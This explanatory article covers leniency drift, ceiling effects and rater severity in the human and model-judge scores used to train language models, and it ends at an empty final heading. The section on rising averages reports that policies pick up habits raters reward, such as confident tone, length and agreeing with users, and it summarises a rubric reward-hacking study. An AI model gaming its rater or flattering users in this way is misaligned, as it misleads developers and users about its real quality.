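# Leniency drift and ceiling effects in human and model-graded preference data

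## How ratings train a model, and three ways a scale loses information

Leniency drift and ceiling effects are faults in the scores that people and AI systems give to language model outputs. A lenient rater scores outputs higher than they deserve, and leniency drifts when the size of that error changes over time. A ceiling effect appears when scores pile up at the top of the scale, where good and excellent outputs receive the same score. Psychologists described such errors long before language models existed. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the word "lenient" to a 1929 description of people who rated well above the middle of their scales. Developers train language models on preference data, the stored judgements of which outputs raters liked and how much, so errors in those judgements can pass into the model.

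### From one prompt to a trained model

A model might be given a prompt asking it to explain how a heat pump can warm a house when the air outside is freezing. The model has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. Because it picks its words partly at random, it can write several different outputs to the same prompt. The first might convey the general idea but muddle what the refrigerant does. The second might be correct but rather dense. The third might be correct and clear, and explain why the pump has to work harder as the weather gets colder.

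A rater then scores the outputs. Human raters are called annotators, and language model raters, which follow written instructions from the developer, are called judges.

The judgement can be a pointwise score, which rates one output on its own, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. It can also be a pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales that add detail to that choice. A five-point scale lets the rater mark one output as better or much better, or mark the two as tied, while an eight-point scale doesn't allow ties. Developers often keep only which output won, so much of the detail goes unused.

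A comparison doesn't record how good an output is in absolute terms. As Lambert notes, the winning output is only better than the alternatives shown, and every one of them may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another limitation, which is that a comparison may hide how strong the preference was. The clear heat-pump answer beats the dense one by a little and the muddled one by a lot, but both results are recorded as wins. Pointwise scores preserve both the quality of each answer and the size of the gap between answers, but only if the rater uses the scale consistently.

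A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list, have a judge answer yes or no to every item, and in one version of the method compute the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If the heat-pump rubric has one criterion of each kind, an output that misses only the optional one earns 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. An output that meets all three earns 1, and so does a far better output that meets the same three.

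Annotators cannot read the very large number of outputs that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on the stored ratings. It gives any output a numerical reward, including outputs that no rater has seen. For pairwise data, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which relates the probability that a rater prefers one output over another to the difference between their rewards. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the reward as a hidden quantity that developers infer from noisy human preferences. If annotators tend to favour long answers, the inferred reward will be higher for long answers too, and the ratings contain nothing that identifies this preference as an error.

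A judge's scores can replace a separate reward model. In one set-up that Gunjal and colleagues tested, a judge scores each output from 1 to 10, and that score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the reward. Other methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization, also do without a separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

The remaining step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company applies it to the models in ChatGPT. The model answers a prompt, a weighted mix of reward signals rates the answer, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy. If the three heat-pump answers score 5, 7 and 9, the policy becomes more likely to produce answers like the third. If they score 8, 10 and 10, the scores provide no basis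 for preferring the clear answer to the dense one.

Developers rarely run this sequence only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how they keep revising the preference data, the reward model and the prompts they test on. A single training run can therefore include ratings from different months, annotators and versions of a judge.

### Three outputs and four raters

Suppose the three answers have true quality 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. Nobody observes true quality, so in practice a reference stands in for it, such as the agreed scores of a trained panel. Every term that follows is relative to that reference.

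Leniency is a rater's systematic tendency to score higher than the reference, whatever the output. Severity is the opposite tendency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes it as how harshly a rater maps quality onto the scale. Some of the older literature used "lenient" more loosely, for any rater whose average score was above the middle of the scale. Saal and colleagues object that this assumes average performance is at the midpoint, when employers try to raise it above that by hiring and training good people. Developers also try to raise their models' average performance above the midpoint.

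| Rater | Quality 5 | Quality 7 | Quality 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Adds 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Shrinks distances from 8 to a quarter, then rounds | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Adds 3, with a maximum of 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.3 |

The rater who adds 1 to every score gets each score wrong but preserves the differences between them. This doesn't affect methods that learn only from differences, such as a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, or group-relative training, which measures each output against the average for its prompt. The error matters when a method uses the score itself. For instance, a developer who keeps only outputs that score 8 or more will keep the dense answer, whose quality is 7 but which this rater scores 8.

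Scale compression is the use of only part of the scale, which makes real differences in quality appear smaller than they are. The compressing rater in the table gives an output of quality $q$ the score $8 + (q-8)/4$, so outputs of quality 5, 7 and 9 score 7.25, 7.75 and 8.25. Anyone who knew the formula could recover the original qualities from these scores. Rounding removes that information, since 7.75 and 8.25 both become 8. Even without rounding, random variation in a rater's scores for the same output can easily hide a half-point gap.

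This rater's average is above the accurate one, so it would seem mildly lenient if judged on the average alone, but it rates the muddled answer two points too high and the best answer one point too low. Saal and colleagues separate "level" effects, which appear in the mean, from "dispersion" effects, which appear in the spread, and they ask for both before anyone draws a conclusion. They also distinguish clustering around the midpoint (central tendency) from restriction of range, which can occur anywhere on the scale. Ratings clustered around 8 are no more useful for telling people apart than ratings clustered around 5. A small spread doesn't prove that a rater is bad, because the outputs may be about equally good.

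The last rater in the table would give 8, 10 and 12, but the scale stops at 10, so the recorded scores are 8, 10 and 10. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores pile up at or near the maximum and differences in quality above that point go unrecorded. The saturation rate, the share of outputs with the maximum score, is two in three here. Even if we know the rater scores 3 points too high, we can't recover the lost difference. Subtracting 3 from each score gives 5, 7 and 7, which leaves the best answer tied with the second best, because a 10 was recorded for a quality of 7 and for a quality of 9.

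In general, a rater who adds $b$ points on a scale with a maximum of 10 gives a 10 to every output of quality $10-b$ or higher. If an earlier, weaker model had written answers of quality 3, 5 and 7, the same rater would have scored them 6, 8 and 10, preserving the differences. Leniency therefore loses information mainly when it pushes scores to the maximum, which happens more often as the model improves, even if the rater doesn't change. A ceiling can also form without leniency. The three-item rubric above had one because an answer that already met all three criteria couldn't score higher by improving further.

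Drift is a change over time in how a rater, or successive versions of a judge, maps quality onto the scale. Suppose a rater scores accurately in January but 2 points too high in June. An answer of quality 8 rated in January gets an 8, and an answer of quality 7 rated in June gets a 9. The order and distances are correct within each month, but across the two months the worse answer gets the higher score. None of the raters in the table scores a worse output above a better one. Comparing outputs only within a month avoids the problem, but pooling the scores to fit a reward model trains the model on the wrong order.

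Human annotators drift as their own judgement shifts, but a model judge can drift overnight because someone replaces the model or edits its instructions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes the basic symptom, a score that changes although the outputs have not. Sunkavalli calls judges that run on a provider's servers "mutable instruments", since the provider can upgrade or withdraw a version while a project still depends on it. Rewording the prompt is enough to cause drift on purpose, and the drift can be towards severity as easily as leniency. In an experiment for *Who Drifted* (2026), the judge and its scale of 0 to 4 stay the same, but a new prompt tells it to keep 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

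### What a rising average can mean

Suppose the average score for the heat-pump prompt goes from 7 to 8 over a few months of training, and the new scores are 6, 8 and 10. Any of three changes could produce these scores. The model may have improved, so that its answers now have quality 6, 8 and 10. The answers may still have quality 5, 7 and 9, but the rater has started adding a point to each. Or the answers may still have quality 5, 7 and 9 and the rater's general standard may be unchanged, but the model has picked up habits that raters reward, such as a confident tone or extra length, which add a point to each score.

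As long as the scores stay clear of the ceiling, the change in the average, $\Delta S$, is a sum:

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta L + \Delta E$$

Here $Q$ is average quality, $L$ is the rater's leniency, and $E$ is the credit that outputs earn for features that please the rater without making the output better. $E$ depends on what the policy writes, while $L$ is independent of it. The scores supply only one number, which is not enough to determine all three. Psychologists met a simpler form of this problem in ratings of people. Saal and colleagues ask whether high marks from many raters for one person reflect leniency or an exceptional person, and ratings of that person alone cannot settle it. Unlike an employee, though, a policy goes through thousands of rounds of adjustment towards whatever its raters score highly.

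For that reason, we should expect training to raise $E$. The reward is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, and the update favours anything that raises it, including the rater's mistakes. Lambert describes a typical course of over-optimisation in which the training reward keeps climbing while real quality rises, peaks and then declines. Agreeableness is a familiar case, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users can favour answers that agree with them.

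The training scores alone cannot separate these terms. One way to isolate $\Delta L$ is to have the rater score old outputs again. The outputs' quality and habits have not changed, so any change in their scores measures $\Delta L$, provided that the rater's standard has shifted equally for old and new work. This does not separate $\Delta Q$ from $\Delta E$. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) work on that problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They score the same outputs with the training judge and with a panel of three stronger judges not used in training, then look for credit that the training judge gives but the panel does not. The method can find only errors that the panel does not share, and they treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

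A falling average is just as ambiguous. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) deals with the case in which people raise their standards, making unchanged models look worse. A flat average near the maximum is even harder to interpret because the sum above no longer holds: the model may be improving, but the scale has no room left to record it. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, observe that a saturated score stops separating outputs exactly when their quality and the stakes of choosing between them are highest.

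## Why human raters become lenient, and when they become harsher

Psychologists' terms for rating errors come from studies of how people such as officers, supervisors and teachers judged others. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers who thought well of a soldier tended to rate him higher on everything from physique to leadership. He called this halo, meaning that one general impression affects the scores on criteria that should be judged separately. Psychologists also came to treat leniency and central tendency as standard rating errors.

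Leniency raises the mean score, central tendency narrows the spread, and halo raises the correlations between criteria, so an annotator who likes the friendly tone of an answer about heat pumps may also give it high marks for accuracy and completeness. Different causes can produce the same pattern. An annotator who gives a muddled answer a 9 may have missed the problem, or noticed it and decided not to record it. Training might help annotators who miss errors, but it won't do much for those who notice errors and don't record them.

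### When a rating has consequences

Managers often notice poor work but don't report it. In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that ratings used for pay or promotion would be more lenient than ratings collected for research, and later studies split about evenly on whether they were right. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, in which experimenters had varied the purpose of the ratings. Ratings for administrative decisions were a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. Noise in ratings makes such a gap look smaller than it is, and correcting for it, with an assumed reliability of 0.60, raised the estimate to 0.32 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about half a point.

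The size of the gap depended heavily on the setting and the raters. It was 0.41 in real workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories, and 0.50 for raters from organisations and 0.22 for students. It was 0.40 when managers rated their subordinates, but only 0.09 when subordinates rated their managers. Some of these comparisons are shaky, since only six of the studies took place in laboratories and only two used behaviourally anchored scales. Three studies also supplied 92% of the total sample, so Jawahar and Williams weighted all studies equally to keep those three from dominating the result.

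Still, the pattern fits the fact that managers have to go on working with the people they rate. Inflating a rating avoids an awkward conversation and may secure a pay rise for someone the manager likes. The same motives can also make managers harsher. Jawahar and Williams cite earlier research on managers who marked down rebellious subordinates despite their good work.

These studies compare ratings made for different purposes, and they don't show whether leniency grows over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) tracked ratings in an online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs, such as programming and data entry, then rate them out of five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating (the scale's saturation rate) rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose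 in four other online marketplaces.

Better work could have produced the same rise, for instance if the site had attracted more skilled workers. To separate the two explanations, Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of employers' satisfaction that should inflate less than the stars. Call the second measure $a$ and the later star rating $s'$. Let $\hat{s}(a)$ be the star rating that went with the same value of $a$ in an early period. Then

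$$\text{inflation} = \mathbb{E}[s'] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{s}(a)]$$

Employers' written comments provided one such measure. Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict stars from the wording of early comments, then applied it to later ones. Actual ratings rose by 0.90, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the ratings predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.61, about two thirds of the rise, to lower standards. The true share would be higher if employers had also become more generous in their comments, calling work "great" that they would once have called "good". In an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden estimated the share at 35 to 45% or more.

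In a cruder check that uses no model, employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating, hidden from workers and other employers. Over nine months from June 2014, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Among employers who privately told the platform they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. They had noticed the bad work but chose not to report it publicly. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

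Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by the cost of giving a bad rating. It harms the worker's prospects, and some of that harm comes back to the employer as guilt or as complaints. In their model an employer reports bad work honestly only if

$$b > c_i\,\Delta w$$

where $b$ is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, $\Delta w$ is the pay that the worker loses through a bad rating, and $c_i$ is the fraction of that loss that employer $i$ feels. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating looks like a warning, so employers become reluctant to give even that. The basic model has only two ratings, good and bad, and there the process slows by itself. As more employers lie, a good rating proves less, the pay gap between well-rated and badly rated workers narrows, and honesty does less damage.

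In March 2015 the platform tested this explanation when it began publishing each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores began to rise at once, but the tone of the written comments barely changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by a small amount, 0.13 points on a ten-point scale or about 8% of a standard deviation, but it kept growing month by month. Workers could hardly retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to hurt workers. They concede that workers may also have started telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

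### Essay markers over days and years

Essay marking is closer to annotation, because the marker reads a stranger's text, applies a written standard and has no working relationship to protect. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift within a scoring session, when markers gradually move away from agreed criteria, from differences in how markers apply the criteria in separate sessions. The distinction matters when planning checks, because a test at the start of each day will catch a change since the day before but not drift during the afternoon.

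Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated each marker's severity in five successive periods of scoring an exam essay. The markers drifted towards the mean rather than all becoming lenient. During scoring, their supervisors received feedback on the drift and passed it on to them. This convergence improves agreement between markers, but a group can converge on the wrong standard.

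Experience seems to do little to prevent drift. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that novices, experienced markers and team leaders scored an English essay with similar accuracy, and that their accuracy changed in similar ways over time, though individual markers still varied a good deal from one point to another. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers the writing paper of a national exam between 2002 and 2014, concludes that individual markers' severity varied too much to be predicted reliably from one year to the next.

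The direction of drift is just as mixed. Researchers at the testing company Measurement Inc. compared successive administrations of a test and found that maths scoring was fairly stable. Markers became slightly more severe on short answers in English, and on essays they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' final scaled scores by less than one point.

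Essay markers drift, but they don't all become more lenient, and in a well-supervised programme the net effect can be small. Changes in severity may not be the main problem. In the simulations in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011), a change in severity barely affected which category an essay ended up in, but a change in how well raters could tell good essays from weak ones did more damage.

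### When bad cases become rare

In all of these settings the standard can move while the quality of the work stays the same, but standards can also move because the quality has changed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other group, that share fell after 200 dots, eventually to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students started calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

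The effect persisted when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. Asking students to answer consistently did not weaken it, but offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent students partly reduced it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

The colour experiments were small, with 21 to 91 students in each, but Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in judgements that call for more thought. In one study, participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to approve 240 scientific research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

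Simulated airport baggage searches seem to contradict this, because people miss more weapons in X-ray images when weapons are rare. They become less willing to call an unclear shape a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the contradiction to feedback in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. In their study, 51 online participants judged coloured dots in two rounds, and the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% in each. In one round, participants learned after every dot whether they had been right. They became stricter about what counted as blue in that round and looser in the round without feedback. Their threshold for blue shifted in both rounds, while their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

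Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, participants notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate. With feedback, they notice which mistakes they make, and the mix of mistakes changes as targets become rare.

Suppose an annotator checks 100 answers about heat pumps for serious errors, catching 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flagging 10% of the acceptable ones. If 50 answers are bad, we should expect five misses and five false alarms. If the model improves until only five are bad, we should expect half a miss and 9.5 false alarms. An annotator who is told the correct result each time will learn that almost all their mistakes are false alarms, and will probably become more lenient. Without that feedback, the annotator will notice only that flags have become rare, and may become harsher, flagging dense but correct answers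 that used to pass.

When excellent answers become common, annotators without feedback may call fewer of them excellent, just as students called fewer dots blue when blue dots became common. That would keep some scores below the ceiling, but it would also make a model's progress look smaller than it was.

Feedback can keep affecting people's judgments after it stops. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues replaced the dots with shapes, and participants who had started with feedback did not loosen their standard at all once the feedback stopped. An annotator's training might therefore affect how they respond to better models weeks later, although no participant in these experiments worked for that long.

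### Annotators of model outputs

None of the studies described so far followed annotators of language model outputs over months or years. Any claim that these annotators drift towards leniency or severity is therefore inferred from studies of employers, essay markers and students judging dots. Some annotation datasets have measurable ceilings, but a ceiling measured at one time doesn't show that annotators' standards have changed.

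The evidence from online marketplaces is the most detailed, but it probably transfers least well to preference data. Employers inflated ratings largely to avoid harming workers, and a language model loses no income from a low score. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products, and they cite research in which the average Amazon review became more negative over time. Annotators may have other reasons to avoid low scores, such as saving time when a platform requires a written justification for every score below 5.

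Fatigue and time pressure could plausibly push scores in more than one direction. In one essay-scoring programme, evening-shift markers were slightly less accurate on average than day-shift markers, but this doesn't show that they were more lenient. A hurried annotator who skips fact-checking will miss errors and score fluent wrong answers too high. Another may give everything a habitual 7, which narrows the spread of scores.

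Many quality checks compare annotators with one another. These checks work well for catching one careless annotator, but they also give annotators a reason to guess what their colleagues will say, and the safest guess is usually a common score. If the whole group becomes lenient together, its members will still agree and the checks will miss the change.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit preference data for shared changes of this kind. They define a rater state shift as a systematic and sustained change in an annotator's condition during the work, including mood and attention. Their main example is an annotator who reads many distressing conversations and comes to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to advice. This shift favours one kind of answer over another, so it is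 not leniency in the strict sense, and pairwise comparison does not protect against it. Leniency towards both answers would cancel out, but a new preference for comforting answers changes which one the annotator chooses.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the comparisons comes from annotators in the shifted state, and the shift raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$. Across the whole dataset that probability rises by $f\delta$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative values of 0.20 and 0.15, which turn an even choice into a 53% preference. A reward model that fits this preference exactly gives the comforting answer an advantage of

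$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

Reinforcement learning can magnify it. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds that the policy writes the comforting answer rather than the other one by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, those odds would more than triple.

Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not shrink $f\delta$. It would also add less information than hiring independent annotators, because people who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of prompts tend to shift together. If annotators work in groups of $n$ and their judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective sample is smaller than the real one by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 20.9, so 1,000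 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators. Testing the reward model on held-out ratings doesn't reveal a shared shift if the same annotators supplied those ratings.

Datasets rarely record how annotators were feeling, so the audit relies on indirect signs. Analysts can use timestamps to measure session length, count the distressing prompts an annotator saw recently, and look for sudden changes in preferences around a rubric update. The hypothesis loses support if preferences are stable after analysts account for the topic, model version and rubric, and gains support if preferences still drift and the drift follows exposure to distressing prompts.

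The framework is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain mostly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material. They have no direct evidence that preference annotators changed in this way. Their proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a public model, to check whether their measures of a comforting style are reliable, but it would not test whether annotators caused that style. A direct test would check whether an annotator's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but companies do not publish the records of individual annotators that this requires.

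## Ceilings in human annotation data, and how to adjust for a lenient rater

The distribution of scores can reveal a ceiling even when annotation data can't reveal drift. Two successive NVIDIA datasets provide an example. In *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators scored some 37,000 outputs from a single model on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same scales for about 21,000 outputs, most of them from newer and stronger models.

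| Attribute | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2024 | Standard deviation, 2023 | Standard deviation, 2024 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 1.27 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
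| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Scores for coherence, which covers clarity and consistency, rose close to the top of the scale. Annotators score in whole points, so a mean of 3.64 requires at least about 64% of the scores to be 4s. The minimum for the 2023 data is 30%. The true shares must be higher, because some outputs scored below 3.

Coherence also became a weaker guide to helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues put down to most outputs now being coherent. Their figures support this explanation. The average difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in coherence is

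$$b = r\,\frac{s_H}{s_C}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores and $s_H$ and $s_C$ are their standard deviations. It comes to about 0.8 points in 2023 and just under 1 point in 2024. An incoherent answer was therefore at least as unhelpful as before, but there were fewer of them, so coherence explained less of the variation.

Helpfulness scores instead spread out, while their mean barely changed. A ceiling can therefore affect one attribute but not another, even when the same annotators score both on the same outputs. The wider spread may come partly from the greater variety of models and partly from a change in procedure. The 2023 annotators scored each answer independently, while the 2024 annotators scored two answers to each prompt one after the other.

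The comparison can't rule out that annotators became more lenient about coherence. The prompts, annotators and instructions all changed along with the models, and Wang and colleagues don't report rescoring the 2023 outputs. Better models are still the more likely explanation, since annotators who were more lenient overall would probably have raised helpfulness and correctness scores by more than about a tenth of a point.

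### How HelpSteer2 raised agreement

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. In the first round of HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465.

The team then clarified the instructions for awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. At least three annotators scored every output, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three scores that agreed best. The annotation vendor also removed annotations from people who often disagreed with the others. These changes raised kappa to 0.706. Finally, the team dropped outputs on which the remaining annotators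 still differed by more than two points, along with the other answer to the same prompt. This removed about 10% of the samples and raised kappa to 0.791. Over the whole project, the filters excluded about half of all annotations.

Some of that gain is built into the method, because discarding disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining scores are more accurate. The method could easily have left out the only annotator who noticed a factual error.

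Agreement on coherence stayed much lower, rising from 0.169 to 0.428, and the ceiling probably explains part of the difference. Suppose two annotators give each of 100 outputs a 3 or a 4, and they agree on 90 of them. If each gives 4s to half the outputs, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each gives 4s to 90 outputs, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is 0.44. Kappa can therefore be low when annotators give nearly every output the top score, even if they usually agree.

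### The many-facet Rasch model

Instead of discarding annotators who disagree, researchers can estimate how severe each one is and adjust for it. Exam boards' standard tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre set out in 1989. It extends Georg Rasch's model, which explains a test answer by the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, and Linacre's version can include the rater as one. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), by Thomas Eckes, explains that without an adjustment, a candidate's result depends partly on whether they happen to get a lenient rater.

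Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the model to language model outputs in this form:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if few outputs do well on it. $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, which is negative for a lenient rater. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ is the extra difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$ with this rater.

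Suppose a heat-pump answer has quality 1, and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold between 4 and 5 are both 0. For a lenient rater with severity −1, the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 1 + 1 = 2, or a probability of 88%. For a severe rater with severity 1, the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

Giving each rater their own thresholds separates severity from scale compression, whereas a simple average mixes the two. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, the middle scores cover a wide range of quality, so most outputs receive those scores. The same equation can describe model judges, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and model raters of summaries.

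### Why raters must score some of the same outputs

We can't observe the values on the right of the equation directly, so software estimates them by finding the combination that makes the recorded scores most likely. This works only if raters score some of the same items. A simplified example in ordinary points, with a lenient rater and a severe one, shows why.

| Answer | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Adjusted score |
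|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – | 6.5 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| C | – | 7 | 8.5 |

On the raw scores, A beats C by one point. But both raters also scored B, and the lenient rater gave it three points more than the severe rater did. If that gap reflects their general standards, we can lower the lenient rater's score for A by 1.5 and raise the severe rater's score for C by 1.5, which puts C two points ahead of A.

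Without B, all we would have is an 8 from one rater and a 7 from the other. Perhaps the raters are equally severe and A is better, or perhaps one is lenient and C is better. The Rasch equation has the same problem. If we add any number $c$ to a rater's severity, and also to the quality of every output that only this rater scored, the predictions don't change:

$$(\theta_n + c) - \delta_i - (\rho_j + c) - \tau_{jk} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

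Linacre's software for fitting the model still prints an answer in this situation. *Subset connectedness*, in the Winsteps manual, warns that this answer is only one of infinitely many that fit equally well.

The overlap can be indirect. If one annotator shares outputs with a second, who shares others with a third, the model can compare all three. If annotators always work in the same pairs, the model can't compare one pair with another, however many outputs they score, because nothing links the pairs. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that unsupervised raters may never change partners, and advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to change the pairings.

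Relying on a single shared output would also be risky, since any mistake in scoring B would carry over into the adjustment of every other score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest collecting three to five ratings per output, with different annotators overlapping on different outputs. The 2023 HelpSteer data had only one annotator per output, so it had no such overlap. HelpSteer2 had at least three per output, but it used about 1,000 annotators, so any given pair rarely scored many of the same outputs.

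When raters have no outputs in common, analysts can assume that each rater received outputs of the same average quality. This is reasonable if the outputs were assigned at random, but not if specialists received the hardest prompts.

It is also unsafe across time. To estimate drift, we can treat an annotator in January and the same annotator in June as two raters. If a newer model wrote all the June outputs, the two have no outputs in common until the annotator rescores some from January.

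### Adjusting the scores of 15 annotators

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the model on data from an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise text using human preferences. Fifteen trained annotators had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 models or model variants, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. There were 6,312 ratings, but only 371 summaries had scores from two or more annotators.

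Most annotators often gave 7s and rarely gave low scores, especially for accuracy and coherence. The scoring guide made this likely because it defined a 7 for accuracy as a summary with no incorrect statements or misleading implications, and a 7 for coherence as one that is perfectly clear. A summary that met the definition could not score higher. The researchers can't say whether the many 7s mean the summaries were good or the annotators couldn't tell the upper scores apart.

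The pile-up affected the agreement figures as described above. Annotators gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence.

Most of the estimated severities were close to zero. Annotators 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while annotators 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. The three severe annotators were the ones whose scores did not pile up at 7, as one would expect if leniency pushes scores to the ceiling. Avoiding the ceiling doesn't make them better at telling summaries apart. Annotator 10 also clustered scores in the middle of the scale, and the researchers flag this person's ratings for closer review.

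Adjusting for the annotators changed the order of the systems. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average. A smaller model also trained on examples came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. A Rasch-type model without rater terms moved the human-feedback model up to second. When the researchers added severity and thresholds for each annotator, two human-feedback models took the top places. One of them got many of its scores from severe annotators and from annotator 10, which would have lowered its raw average.

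Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, and there are reasons to be cautious about the new order. Most annotators scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a severe annotator would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. That should leave the raw ranking largely intact, so differences in severity may not explain the whole change. The researchers also had to fit the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a combined version. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so comparisons between systems depend on the assumption used to set one. Nobody knows the true order of these systems, so the adjusted ranking cannot be checked against it.

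### What adjustment cannot recover

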